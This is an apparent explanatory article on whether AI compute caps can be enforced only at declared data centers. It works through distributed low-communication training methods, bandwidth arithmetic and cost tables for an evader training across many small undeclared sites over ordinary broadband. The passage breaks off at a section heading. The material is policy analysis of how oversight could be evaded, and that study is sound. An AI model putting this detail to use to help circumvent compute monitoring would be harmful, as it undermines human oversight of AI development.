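# Can AI Compute Caps Be Enforced Only at Declared Facilities When Fast Internet Is Available Elsewhere?

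## What compute caps are and why enforcement starts with declared facilities

A compute cap is a legal or treaty limit on the total computation a developer may use to train an AI model. Caps target computation because developers have made models more capable largely by using more of it in training. Computation is a cruder measure than capability, but a developer can calculate it in advance. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and once training is over, any dangerous model would already exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives this reason for building its draft treaty around computation. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI more capable than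 humans.

### Training compute, chips and links

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. During training, computers run text through the model, compare its predictions with what the text actually contained, and adjust every parameter slightly to make the next prediction better. The unit of this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The standard estimate of the total is

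C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four more to work out the correction. A model with 70 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Speed is measured separately, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or twice as many 8-bit operations, which are less precise. Policy writers state a site's capacity in H100-equivalents, whichever chips it holds. Total compute is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the share of that speed the run uses, and the duration. At 8-bit precision and half of full speed, about 13,000 H100s would need three months to perform 10^26 FLOP.

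No single chip can do this work in a reasonable time, so thousands of chips share one model and exchange partial results throughout the run. Builders join them into pods, groups of chips inside a data center with very fast links between them. A standard Nvidia pod holds 256 H100s, and Google has built pods of nearly 9,000 of its own chips. Bandwidth is the rate at which a link carries data, measured in megabits (Mbps) or gigabits (Gbps, or Gbit/s) per second, with eight bits to a byte. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), Robi Rahman, also of MIRI, cites April 2026 averages of 310 Mbps down and 57 Mbps up for American internet connections, and 207 and 47 Mbps for Chinese ones. He puts links between servers in a modern data center at 400 Gbps or more. Sending a 100-gigabyte file takes about four hours at the average American upload speed and two seconds at 400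 Gbps.

### Thresholds exist, caps do not

As of December 2026, no country enforces a cap on training compute, and no treaty sets one. Several laws contain compute thresholds, but a developer who crosses one takes on duties and may continue training. In the table below, only the draft by Scher and colleagues includes a ban.

| Training compute | Rule | Status | Consequence of crossing it |
|---|---|---|---|
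| 10^22 FLOP | Draft agreement | Proposal | Developer must report the run beforehand and obtain inspectors' approval |
| 10^24 FLOP | Draft agreement | Proposal | Ban |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | In force | Developer must run safety evaluations and adversarial tests |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | In force | Developer must meet transparency rules and report incidents; penalties reach $1 million |
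| 10^26 FLOP | US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 to January 2025 | Developer had to report the run and its security practices |

The draft agreement also bans more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on models that existed before it took effect, because many of them were already trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and anyone can download some of them.

New York and Illinois have joined California in passing laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). There is still no comprehensive federal AI statute, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). In late November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized a proposed federal safety threshold of 10^25 FLOP. He argued that it could burden smaller developers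 and put today's leading models at roughly 10^27, as reported in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). By his estimate, the draft agreement's ban would begin at a thousandth of the compute used to train today's leading models.

The closest thing to a hard limit now in force covers computing speed, and only for some customers. Since November 19, 2026, the US Commerce Department has required a license for advanced chips bound for any data center that gives companies from China and certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the figure as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores 15,824, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. The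 license requirement does not limit how long a customer may run the chips or how large a model they may train.

### Why regulators look at large data centers

Compliance with a compute cap is easiest to check where the chips already are. Developers of leading models gather their chips at large sites because chips close together can use very fast links, one crew can repair all of them, and a training run recovers more easily when hardware fails. These sites use so much electricity and cover so much ground that, in Rahman's judgment, nobody can hide them from satellite images and monitoring of the power grid.

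Few companies own such buildings. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) observed that developers of the most advanced AI either ran their own data centers or worked with a few large cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A regulator could therefore reach most of the relevant activity through a handful of firms, which already keep records of how much computing each customer uses. The Commerce Department similarly estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds it was proposing.

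The usual design therefore has owners register their sites with an authority, which may then inspect them and monitor what the chips are doing. These registered sites are called declared facilities. An undeclared site is any place with AI chips that the authority has not been told about, whether or not the rules required anyone to report it. An evader is a company, group or state that tries to train above the cap without being detected.

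A registration rule needs a minimum size because training a model uses the same arithmetic as rendering a video game, and no authority can inspect every computer. Smaller sites are also harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that sites of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find those of around 10,000. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. These are estimates from people who favor the treaty, and nobody has run such a search.

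The cap also limits how high the minimum size can be set. Scher and colleagues set the minimum at 16 H100-equivalents, which is about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025 and more than almost any individual owns. Running at half of full speed with 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s perform 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and need two years to reach 10^24. So a hobbyist with a permitted machine could stray into the range where the agreement requires approval, but would find it impractical to reach the range it forbids.

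That calculation covers one site working alone. If ten sites of 16 chips could train one model together with no loss of efficiency, they would reach 10^24 in about ten weeks, and none of them would be registered with the authority. Training one model on groups of chips at separate sites is called distributed training, and each group is a node. Whether a size threshold protects a cap therefore depends on how efficiently nodes can train a model together, which depends in part on the links between them.

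### Link speed is already in the rules

Lawmakers have used network speed to decide when separate machines count as one cluster. Executive Order 14110, published as the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required owners of large clusters to report the clusters' locations and computing power. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the order defined such a cluster as machines in a single data center, connected by networking of over 100 Gbit/s, with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision.

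The department's own version, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), kept the capacity figure, raised the networking speed to more than 300 Gbit/s and dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data center. The higher speed excludes some slower clusters from the definition, while dropping the location condition brings in clusters spread over several buildings. The rule never took effect. AGORA (2024), an online tracker of AI law, lists it as neither enacted nor finalized, and the order behind it lapsed in January 2025.

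Neither version would have done much to enforce a cap. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at full capacity, performs 10^26 FLOP in under 12 days. One with a tenth of that capacity could do the same in about four months without having to be reported. The order did not depend on catching such a cluster, because developers separately had to report the run itself. An authority that expects some developers to lie cannot rely on their reports, which is why the draft treaty's size threshold is thousands of times lower.

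The draft agreement calls anything above that threshold a covered chip cluster, and its parties would have 120 days to find all of them and move them into declared facilities. In the original definition a cluster was covered if its computing capacity exceeded 16 H100-equivalents. Chips counted together if any one of these things was true:

- they were in the same physical place;
- the bandwidth between their separate servers added up to more than 25 Gbit/s;
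- they were "networked to perform workloads together".

Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would qualify. (In April 2026 MIRI added a limit on the chips' memory to the definition.)

The 25 Gbit/s figure was a compromise. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the drafters wanted a rule that ordinary people would never break by accident but that would still stop anyone from linking small unmonitored clusters to train a dangerous model. That speed is slower than the connections between AI chips in data centers but faster than almost any home or ordinary business connection, and about 80 times the average American download speed. The drafters were relying on a common belief among model developers that consumer internet connections are impractically slow for training.

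If that belief is wrong, an evader can stay under the speed figure by using slower links, but the clause about workloads still applies. Sixty nodes of 16 chips, in separate rented offices and connected by household broadband to train one model, form a single covered cluster however slow the broadband is. The agreement also forbids splitting up chips to escape registration or moving them between sites to defeat monitoring. So the draft has prohibited distributed training across undeclared sites from the start. But, as MIRI puts it, "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable." An inspector who finds one of those offices will see 16 chips, which is a legal number, and the owner can deny that they are part of a larger cluster.

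The new American export rule has the same problem. Its limit applies to one data center or to "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads, so the authority has to learn whether data centers are sharing them before it can add up their chips.

### Three ways to regulate bandwidth

People who discuss compute caps bring up bandwidth for three purposes, and they often mistake an argument against one for an argument against all three.

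One proposal is to deny fast internet connections to places outside declared facilities. It would apply to internet providers and their customers, and would aim to make distributed training physically impossible, or at least slow and expensive. Rahman considers this proposal infeasible.

Bandwidth can also serve as a legal definition, as in the executive order and the 25 Gbit/s clause. The authority uses the speed of a link to decide whether two groups of chips count as one, and therefore who must register, without slowing anyone's connection. Even a clear definition can miss an evader whose links are slower than the threshold.

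The remaining idea is an interconnect limit, a ceiling on the bandwidth between pods inside a declared facility. Running a finished model to answer users' requests, called inference, needs much less traffic between pods than large-scale training does. A well-chosen ceiling might therefore let a data center keep serving users while making it a poor place to train. Rahman's objection to policing the world's broadband does not apply to this proposal, because inspectors can check the cables inside a declared facility. An interconnect limit can fail in other ways, such as when training moves to places with no inspectors.

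All three affect whether a cap can work when the authority watches only declared facilities. If a large run needs links that exist only inside big data centers, an evader has to build something visible, and the registration rule should catch it. Rahman argues that newer low-communication methods, in which nodes exchange compressed updates only occasionally, could in theory bring the bandwidth requirement below 100 Mbps, a speed many households already have. The question is whether a cap can still be enforced at declared facilities alone when an evader can order a fast enough connection for any other address.

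## How much data a training run must send between sites

An evader with chips at several addresses has to keep all of them working on one model. The ordinary way to do that is data parallelism, in which every node holds a complete copy of the model. The copies start out identical, and each training step leaves them identical:

1. Each node takes its own batch of text and runs it through its copy.
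2. From the errors, the node calculates a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives the direction and size of the correction.
3. The nodes exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Each node applies the averaged correction to its copy.

The result is the same as if one large machine had processed all the batches together. But the gradient has one value for every model parameter, and the nodes have to exchange it at every step.

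*How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates how long it would take to send the data for training DeepSeek-V3 over home broadband. DeepSeek-V3 is a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, or about 235,000 steps. At 32 bits per number, sending one gradient and receiving one means moving 43 trillion bits. At 60 Mbps, a typical household upload speed, that takes 8 days per step and about 5,000 years for the whole run. The estimate is a little high, since developers often use 16-bit numbers and a line can send and receive at once. With both adjustments, the transfers would still take more than 1,000 years.

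Researchers have cut the traffic between sites by exchanging data less often, sending less each time, and sending while the chips keep working, and the savings multiply when these methods are combined.

### Exchanging less often

In local SGD (stochastic gradient descent, the basic training procedure), each node takes many steps on its own before the nodes average their copies of the model. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication") made this work well for language models. Each node trains alone for H steps, called local or inner steps, and then subtracts its current parameters from the ones it started with. The nodes average these differences and treat the average as one large gradient, which they apply with momentum, so part of the previous rounds' correction carries over. All nodes then continue from the same updated model.

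If each site trains for H steps between exchanges, traffic falls by a factor of H. The copies drift apart between exchanges, so their average is a slightly worse correction than a fresh gradient. Epoch AI reports that DiLoCo's developers went up to 500 local steps with only a small loss of quality. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, varied H from 1 to 300 and found that larger models tolerate infrequent exchange better than small ones.

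Exchanging data less often is not enough by itself, since doing so 500 times less often would still only cut 5,000 years to ten. In a simulation by Charles and colleagues, training a model with 405 billion parameters, with 300 local steps between exchanges, needed 0.7 Gbit/s between sites to spend half the time computing.

### Sending less each time

A node can shrink its update by using fewer bits for each number (quantization) or by sending only the numbers that matter most (sparsification). Both methods discard information, but error feedback recovers most of it. The node keeps a running total of what it left out and adds that total to its next update, so small corrections that keep pointing the same way build up until they are large enough to send.

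Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, combined all of this with local steps in a method called SparseLoCo. Simply sending the largest values on top of DiLoCo had worked badly. They suspect that DiLoCo's momentum kept reapplying the same few large corrections. So they dropped the shared momentum and found that each node's private tally does much the same job. After each round a node's procedure is:

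tally = 0.95 × old tally + new difference

send the largest values in the tally, at 2 bits each

subtract from the tally whatever was sent

One test compared three ways of training a 512-million-parameter model on eight nodes. Ordinary data-parallel training sent about 1 gigabyte per exchange, 2,445 times, and reached a loss of 2.69 (loss is the standard measure of prediction error, and lower is better). DiLoCo, which exchanged data only once every 15 steps, sent half a gigabyte 163 times and reached 2.76. SparseLoCo sent 17 megabytes 163 times and reached 2.70. Compared with ordinary training, SparseLoCo cut each node's total traffic nearly 900-fold with almost no drop in quality.

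There is a limit to how far the data can be compressed. In the tests, sending two bits per value worked as well as sending 32, but sending one bit raised the loss to 4.79, too high for the model to be useful. Sending randomly chosen values instead of the largest ones raised the loss from 2.70 to 2.98.

### Sending while the chips work

Even a compressed update takes minutes to send over a slow line, and in plain DiLoCo the chips sit idle in the meantime. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, had the nodes keep training while the update was in transit. But the averaged update is then out of date when it arrives, because every node has since changed its copy of the model.

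Their solution was to cut the model into fragments of three layers and exchange one fragment at a time on a rotating schedule. Each fragment is small enough to arrive within a few steps, so it is never badly out of date, and the connection carries data at a steady rate instead of in bursts. Each node then blends the averaged fragment it receives with its own current version. Delays of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%, though the team advises a limit of five steps.

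Using two nodes, 4-bit numbers and 100 local steps, the researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens and exchanged 11 terabytes of data. Data-parallel training would have exchanged 4,418 terabytes. Both versions reached a loss of 2.45, and the streaming version did slightly better on two of three further tests and worse on the third. The researchers estimate that on a 1 Gbit/s link the streaming run would take under 9 hours, compared with 1,097 hours for data-parallel training.

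Splitting the model into fragments appears to be essential. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes an attempt to use the overlap without splitting the model, but training became unstable and failed after 500 to 900 steps. The overlap also saved hardly any time at low bandwidth.

In simulation, Streaming DiLoCo needs 1 to 5 Gbit/s to keep the chips busy 95% of the time when training models of 1 billion to 100 billion parameters. This is 10 to 50 times the 100 Mbit/s that Rahman assumes an evader has, so sparsification would have to reduce traffic by that factor. Sarfi and colleagues combined SparseLoCo with the fragment schedule on a 1-billion-parameter model split into three fragments, and cut peak traffic to a third with no change in loss.

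### The bandwidth condition

All three savings fit in one inequality. A node can compute without waiting for its connection if

N × b ÷ (c × W) ≤ H × t

where N is the number of parameters, b the bits per number before compression, c the compression ratio, W the bandwidth in bits per second, H the number of local steps and t the time one step takes. The left side is the time needed to send one update, and the right side is the time the chips spend computing between exchanges. A node that cannot overlap the two has to add them together.

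One uncompressed update to a model with 160 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, is 2.56 trillion bits and takes 7.1 hours to send over a 100 Mbps line. At Rahman's default compression ratio of 150×, it would take just under 3 minutes.

That ratio comes from Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that volunteers trained over the internet with SparseLoCo. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports compression of "more than 146×", which is relative to 32-bit precision. The method divides the update into blocks of 4,096 values and sends 64 from each block. Each value sent takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position, for a total of 896 bits per block. An uncompressed block takes 131,072 bits at 32-bit precision, which is 146 times as much, and 65,536 bits at 16-bit precision, which is 73 times as much.

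The published figure is relative to 32-bit numbers, so applying it to a 16-bit update counts the same saving twice. After correcting for this, the 160-billion-parameter example takes about 6 minutes instead of 3. Sarfi and colleagues have since developed a shorter code for the positions, which recovers some of the difference. It needs between 5.6 and 8.9 bits, depending on how many values each block keeps.

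The correction makes little difference to whether such a run is possible. Suppose each node has 16 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, which are as fast as H100s but have more memory, running at half their full 8-bit speed. If each node processes about 393,000 tokens per step, as the Covenant nodes did, a step takes 24 seconds and 30 local steps take 12 minutes, so six minutes of sending fits comfortably within that time. An evader whose line was too slow could double the number of local steps, which lowers efficiency by a point or two in Rahman's model.

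Model size turns out not to matter here. By the formula C = 6 × N × D, the time per step is 6 × N × B ÷ S, where B is the number of tokens a node handles per step and S is its actual computing speed. N appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels:

W ≥ b × S ÷ (6 × c × H × B)

With the numbers above, the node needs about 49 Mbps of upload bandwidth whether the model has 10 billion or 160 billion parameters. The average American connection uploads at 57 Mbps. A faster node needs more bandwidth because it finishes its local steps sooner, so a rule that keeps unregistered sites small also limits the bandwidth each one needs.

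Downloading is harder, and the inequality does not account for it. In the Covenant run, every node fetched the compressed update of every other node, so download traffic grew with the number of participants. With 20 nodes and 160 billion parameters, each node would have to fetch 19 updates per round. That takes nearly two hours at 100 Mbps, or 36 minutes at the American average of 310 Mbps, and the evader would have to raise the number of local steps to about 90. The step counts in Rahman's bandwidth table fit a more favorable assumption, that each node receives one compressed update per round however many nodes take part. This would require a relay that adds up the updates and compresses the total again. The second compression is not trivial, because each node picks its own 1.6% of values to send and the sum of 20 updates could have up to 31% of its values filled in. The Covenant run did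 not use such a relay, so its 146× compression figure applies only to uploads.

### Models too large for one node

Data parallelism requires each node to hold the whole model. During training, chips commonly store each parameter along with two running averages that help set the size of its next correction. At 32 bits each, these take 12 bytes per parameter. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, so they cannot hold much more than 100 billion parameters, even with nothing else in memory. Rahman's configurations put 91 billion parameters on sixteen H100s.

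Pipeline parallelism avoids this by dividing the model by layers. The first node holds the first group of layers, the second node holds the next group, and so on. For each batch, every node sends its activations, the intermediate results for each token, to the next node. Corrections then pass back from each node to the one before it.

This traffic is difficult to reduce. A node cannot skip 30 exchanges, because the next node has nothing to work on until the activations arrive. The Covenant model produces 8,192 numbers per token at each layer. For 393,000 tokens at 16 bits, that is 52 billion bits in each direction at every step, or almost 9 minutes each way at 100 Mbps. Pluralis Research, a company working on decentralized training, has compressed activations up to 100-fold and trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way, according to Epoch AI. At that ratio, the transfer takes about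 5 seconds each way. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the traffic but roughly quadruples the computation, so large models also send less data relative to their computation.

An evader can combine the two methods by splitting each copy of the model across a group of two or more nodes and having the groups exchange updates through DiLoCo. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) describes how to apply SparseLoCo separately to each section of the pipeline, so that a node only has to exchange updates for the layers it holds.

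Rahman finds the combination worthwhile when the connection is very slow, around 10 Mbps, or when a run has thousands of nodes. In a run that large, a model small enough for a single node would be so small that most of the available computation would go to waste. But compressing activations introduces errors at every boundary between nodes, and these accumulate. Under Rahman's conservative assumptions, a pipeline of eight nodes keeps only 56% of its effective compute. This part of Rahman's model has the least experimental support.

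### Reinforcement learning sends mostly text

So far this section has covered only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow it with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at tasks such as math problems, a program scores them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

Generating the attempts takes most of the chip time but needs very little bandwidth. Each node downloads the current model, generates attempts and sends them back as text. An attempt of several thousand tokens is a few tens of kilobytes, while a compressed pretraining update is gigabytes. The nodes also don't need to exchange data with each other.

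The large transfer is the model. A model with 32 billion parameters takes 64 gigabytes at 16 bits, which an average American connection downloads in about 28 minutes. The node can keep working during the download, because attempts from a slightly outdated model are still useful. The lag is typically two to five versions, according to Epoch AI.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes the first large test, in which the company Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to train a model of that size on a worldwide network open to anyone. Epoch AI counts more than 800 participating nodes and estimates that generating attempts took four times as much compute as the training itself. Ordinary internet connections can therefore support roughly four-fifths of the computation. The remaining fifth still has to run on well-connected chips or use the methods described above.

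INTELLECT-2 started from an existing model, QwQ-32B, which someone else had already pretrained, so it is limited evidence about enforcing a cap on total compute. It is more relevant to the draft agreement's separate limit on further training of older models. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a single cluster.

### What developers have trained over the internet

The first sizable run was INTELLECT-1, also by Prime Intellect. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*) trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using up to 14 nodes at a time on three continents and hardware from 30 independent providers. Each node had eight H100s. They used DiLoCo with 100 local steps between exchanges and sent updates as 8-bit numbers, without sparsification. Epoch AI reports that a node computed for about 38 minutes and then spent about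 7 exchanging updates, while Lidin and colleagues put the average exchange at 8.3 minutes. At 8 bits per parameter, the update is 10 gigabytes, so sending it in 7 minutes takes at least 190 Mbps.

Covenant-72B came a little over a year later, with a model seven times larger. Up to 20 nodes took part at once, averaging 17, and at least 70 participants came and went during the run. Lidin and colleagues admitted anyone with suitable hardware, normally eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, and a checking system tested each update before including it. Nodes took 30 local steps in 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for 70 seconds. The chips were therefore computing 94.5% of the time, even though computing paused during each exchange.

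That percentage is high partly because the nodes computed slowly. Thirty steps on 393,000 tokens take about 5 × 10^18 FLOP per node. Over 20 minutes, that is the output of four or five H100s at full speed, although each node had eight newer and faster chips. If the nodes had run at 40% of their rated speed, as Sarfi and colleagues assume in their own simulations, the same work would have taken 6 minutes, and the 70-second exchange would have lowered the percentage to about 84%, which is still good enough for training.

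The reported connection speeds are also hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. Each node reportedly downloaded at no more than 500 megabits per second and uploaded at no more than 110. A compressed update for this model is about 2 gigabytes. Sending it at 110 megabits per second would take over 2 minutes, and downloading 19 others at 500 would take 10 minutes, yet the whole exchange lasted 70 seconds. The times roughly fit if the speeds are in megabytes per second, which would put the nodes' connections at about 4 gigabits per second. If so, the run shows that training works over commercial internet connections, but it is weaker evidence that it works over household ones.

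The resulting models vary widely. Lidin and colleagues tested several of them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, where guessing scores 25%:

| Model | Trained | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
| Consilience 40B | Over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
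| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| K2 Diamond | In one cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | In one cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

On some tests, Covenant-72B matches two models of similar size that were trained on ordinary clusters, and it used less computation than either. It trails both on others, including one of common-sense sentence completion. The training data also differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of distributing the work. Sarfi and colleagues list Covenant-72B at 61.1% on MMLU after about a trillion tokens, which suggests that part of its lead came from a short final phase of training on higher-quality text. Llama 2, one of the two comparison models, dates from 2023 and is several generations behind.

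Covenant-72B used about half of the 10^24 FLOP at which the draft agreement's ban would begin, and about a two-thousandth of Sacks's estimate for today's leading models. The July 2026 version of the paper by Sarfi and colleagues, several of whom work for the company behind the run, still describes it as the largest of its kind. Epoch AI calculated in late 2025 that the computation used in such projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, and expects the number of willing chip owners to limit them more than bandwidth will.

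Google has been working on a different weakness of the original DiLoCo, in which all nodes exchange at the same moment, so a slow or failed node holds up the rest. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), each node sends fragments to a central server whenever it is ready, and the server averages whatever has arrived. With eight nodes and models of up to 9 billion parameters, this method matched the quality of data-parallel training with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. In a simulation of 1.2 million failure-prone chips, it spent 88% of its time on useful work, against 58% for the standard method. It also worked with a mix of two chip generations and with nodes that joined partway through.

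An evader with rented offices and secondhand chips would want all of those properties. But the experiments ran on Google's own network and sent one of 24 fragments of the model at every step. For the 9-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits per parameter, sending each fragment would take a minute at 100 Mbps. To use this method over broadband, the evader would have to add SparseLoCo's heavy compression.

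### What each extra node costs in quality

None of these internet runs combined updates from more than about 20 nodes at once. With more nodes, more copies of the model drift apart, and averaging their updates gives a less accurate correction.

Charles and colleagues measured this on models from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, split across one, two, four or eight nodes, with the same amount of text for each model size. Their fitted formula for the loss is

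L ≈ 19.2 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

where N is the number of parameters and M the number of nodes. Going from one node to eight raises the loss by 2.4%. To win that back, a developer would need a model about 28% larger and, to keep the proportions, 28% more text, which multiplies the compute by 1.6. Epoch AI did its own conversion from the same paper and got about 1.5×. Continuing at that rate, it estimates that 10,000 nodes would need six times the compute of a single cluster. The fitted formula gives about nine times.

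Both figures are averages over model sizes, and the penalty shrank steadily as the models grew. With eight nodes, the loss was 3.9% worse than with data-parallel training at 35 million parameters and 1.1% worse at 2.4 billion. At 10 billion parameters, the largest size tested, the loss was only 0.3% worse with four nodes and slightly better with two. An evader training a model with 100 billion parameters might therefore face a smaller penalty than the formula implies.

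The penalty also grows with the number of local steps between synchronizations, and a slower connection means taking more of them. Sarfi and colleagues trained their 512-million-parameter model on 32 nodes and reached a best loss of 2.88 with 50 local steps and 2.77 with 15, against 2.69 on a single cluster. By the exponent from Charles and colleagues, the first gap is equivalent to about four times the compute and the second to a little under two times, though this conversion is rough because the two teams used different data. An evader with a slow connection therefore has to buy more chips to get the same result.

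Rahman's projections for larger runs go well beyond the experiments behind them, which used at most 16 nodes and 16 billion parameters. Rahman applies the fitted penalties to as many as 250 times more nodes.

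## Whether fast connections can be kept from undeclared sites

Rahman concludes that "it is unfortunately infeasible to prevent evaders from getting fast internet connections." A node with 16 H100s needs an upload speed of roughly 50 Mbps to take part in a large training run without waiting for its connection. If an authority could hold every address outside the declared facilities well below that speed, splitting a run across small sites would become slow and expensive, and it might be enough to watch the big data centers.

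The argument takes up a few sentences of an appendix and comes down to four premises:

- A node needs no more speed than an ordinary household already has.
- A better line costs almost nothing compared with the chips at a node.
- There are too many broadband customers to audit them all.
- A cap low enough to matter would cut everyone's service far below today's speeds, which the public would not accept.

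The premise about cost is hard to dispute, but the premise about auditing is weaker than it looks because some kinds of cap would not require auditing customers.

### What a slow line costs an evader

Connection speed makes a large difference to an evader. Rahman used a simulator to find the cheapest set of nodes, each with no more computing power than 16 H100s, that could perform 10^25 FLOP within about two years. The table's last column uses Rahman's estimate that the run costs about three times as much over 100 Mbps lines as in one cluster, which implies a single-cluster cost of about $10 million.

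| Speed at each node | Nodes | Model size (parameters) | Hardware cost | Multiple of single-cluster cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbps | 16 | 91 billion | $12.9 million | 1.3 |
| 300 Mbps | 23 | 91 billion | $18.6 million | 1.9 |
| 100 Mbps | 34 | 160 billion | $30.7 million | 3 |
| US average (310 Mbps down, 57 up) | 34 | 160 billion | $30.7 million | 3 |
| Chinese average (207 down, 47 up) | 38 | 160 billion | $34.3 million | 3.4 |
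| 30 Mbps | 168 | 250 billion | $118.6 million | 12 |
| 10 Mbps | 3,082 | 310 billion | $2.79 billion | 280 |

Cutting the speed from 1 Gbps to 100 Mbps multiplies the cost by 2.4. Another tenfold cut, to 10 Mbps, multiplies it by 91. A low enough cap could therefore deter many evaders, so Rahman's case depends on the claim that nobody can impose one.

The $2.79 billion figure may be too high, though, because it would mean that the chips stand idle about 99% of the time. At 40% of full speed, which the costs in the faster rows imply, 3,082 of these nodes would perform about 2.5 × 10^27 operations in two years. Rahman's efficiency factor of 0.42 for this setup would reduce that to about 10^27, but in the table the nodes achieve only 10^25. The chips are probably idle because the simulator splits each copy of the model between two nodes here, and the two have to swap intermediate results at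 every training step. Rahman also writes that nodes could cope with slower lines by compressing their updates further and exchanging them less often. If a cheaper arrangement of that kind works at this scale, a 10 Mbps cap would deter less than the table suggests.

The faster rows instead understate the data sent and the speed needed, because Rahman's compression ratio counts one saving twice. A real run would send up to twice as much data and need up to twice the speed. With that correction, the cost on an average American line would be between $34 million and $119 million.

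### Ordinary lines are just about fast enough

According to Rahman, a run of more than 10^25 FLOP needs less than 40 Mbps of traffic at each node, which an average American household's connection can carry. Upload speed is the tighter limit because home connections have always had much slower uploads than downloads. Published figures for upload speed vary widely.

Ookla, the company behind the Speedtest app and the source of Rahman's averages, measured a median American upload speed of 68 Mbps on fixed lines in the first quarter of 2026. That is three times the figure for early 2022, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla*. SpeedOf.Me, a competing speed test, puts the median at 38.5 Mbps. OpenVault's *Upstream Ascending* (2026) instead uses network data from millions of subscribers to report the upload speeds that cable companies set for their customers. These speeds averaged 47.3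 Mbps in the second quarter of 2026, up by a third in a year.

These numbers fall on both sides of the 50 Mbps a node needs, so the typical American line is only just fast enough. Many lines are too slow. T-Mobile's wireless home internet had a median upload speed of 18.1 Mbps in the second quarter of 2026, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, and Starlink's satellite uploads in the United States ran at 16.9 Mbps in 2025, according to Telecompetitor. Rahman puts upload speed in China at 47 Mbps, which is slightly too slow, but the shortfall raises the cost of the run by only 12%.

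An evader could get faster uploads than a typical line allows, however, by choosing addresses with fiber. OpenVault's *OVBI* (2026) found that, on a single American network selling both cable and fiber, cable customers could upload at 17.3 Mbps on average and fiber customers at 677 Mbps. AT&T's fiber customers had a median upload speed of 321 Mbps in the first half of 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla*. AT&T's fiber reaches 32 million locations and Verizon's about 18 million, according to TelecomLead's *US Broadband Speeds Surge in H2 2025*. The run in Rahman's table needs 34 locations. Fiber would also ease the downloads, which strain an average home line once there are dozens of nodes.

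### A better line costs next to nothing

Rahman says that each node holds "hundreds of thousands of dollars worth of hardware". In the table, the figure is $700,000 to $900,000, including servers and networking. An internet line at $300 a month would cost $7,200 over a two-year run, about 1% of the cost of the node.

The table also shows how much an evader would pay for a faster connection. Moving from 100 Mbps to 1 Gbps cuts the hardware bill by $17.8 million, because the run needs 16 nodes instead of 34. Spread over those 16 nodes for two years, the saving is about $46,000 per line per month. Regulators could not plausibly tax or price fast connections high enough to deter such a customer without making them unaffordable for everyone else.

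### Too many customers, but few providers

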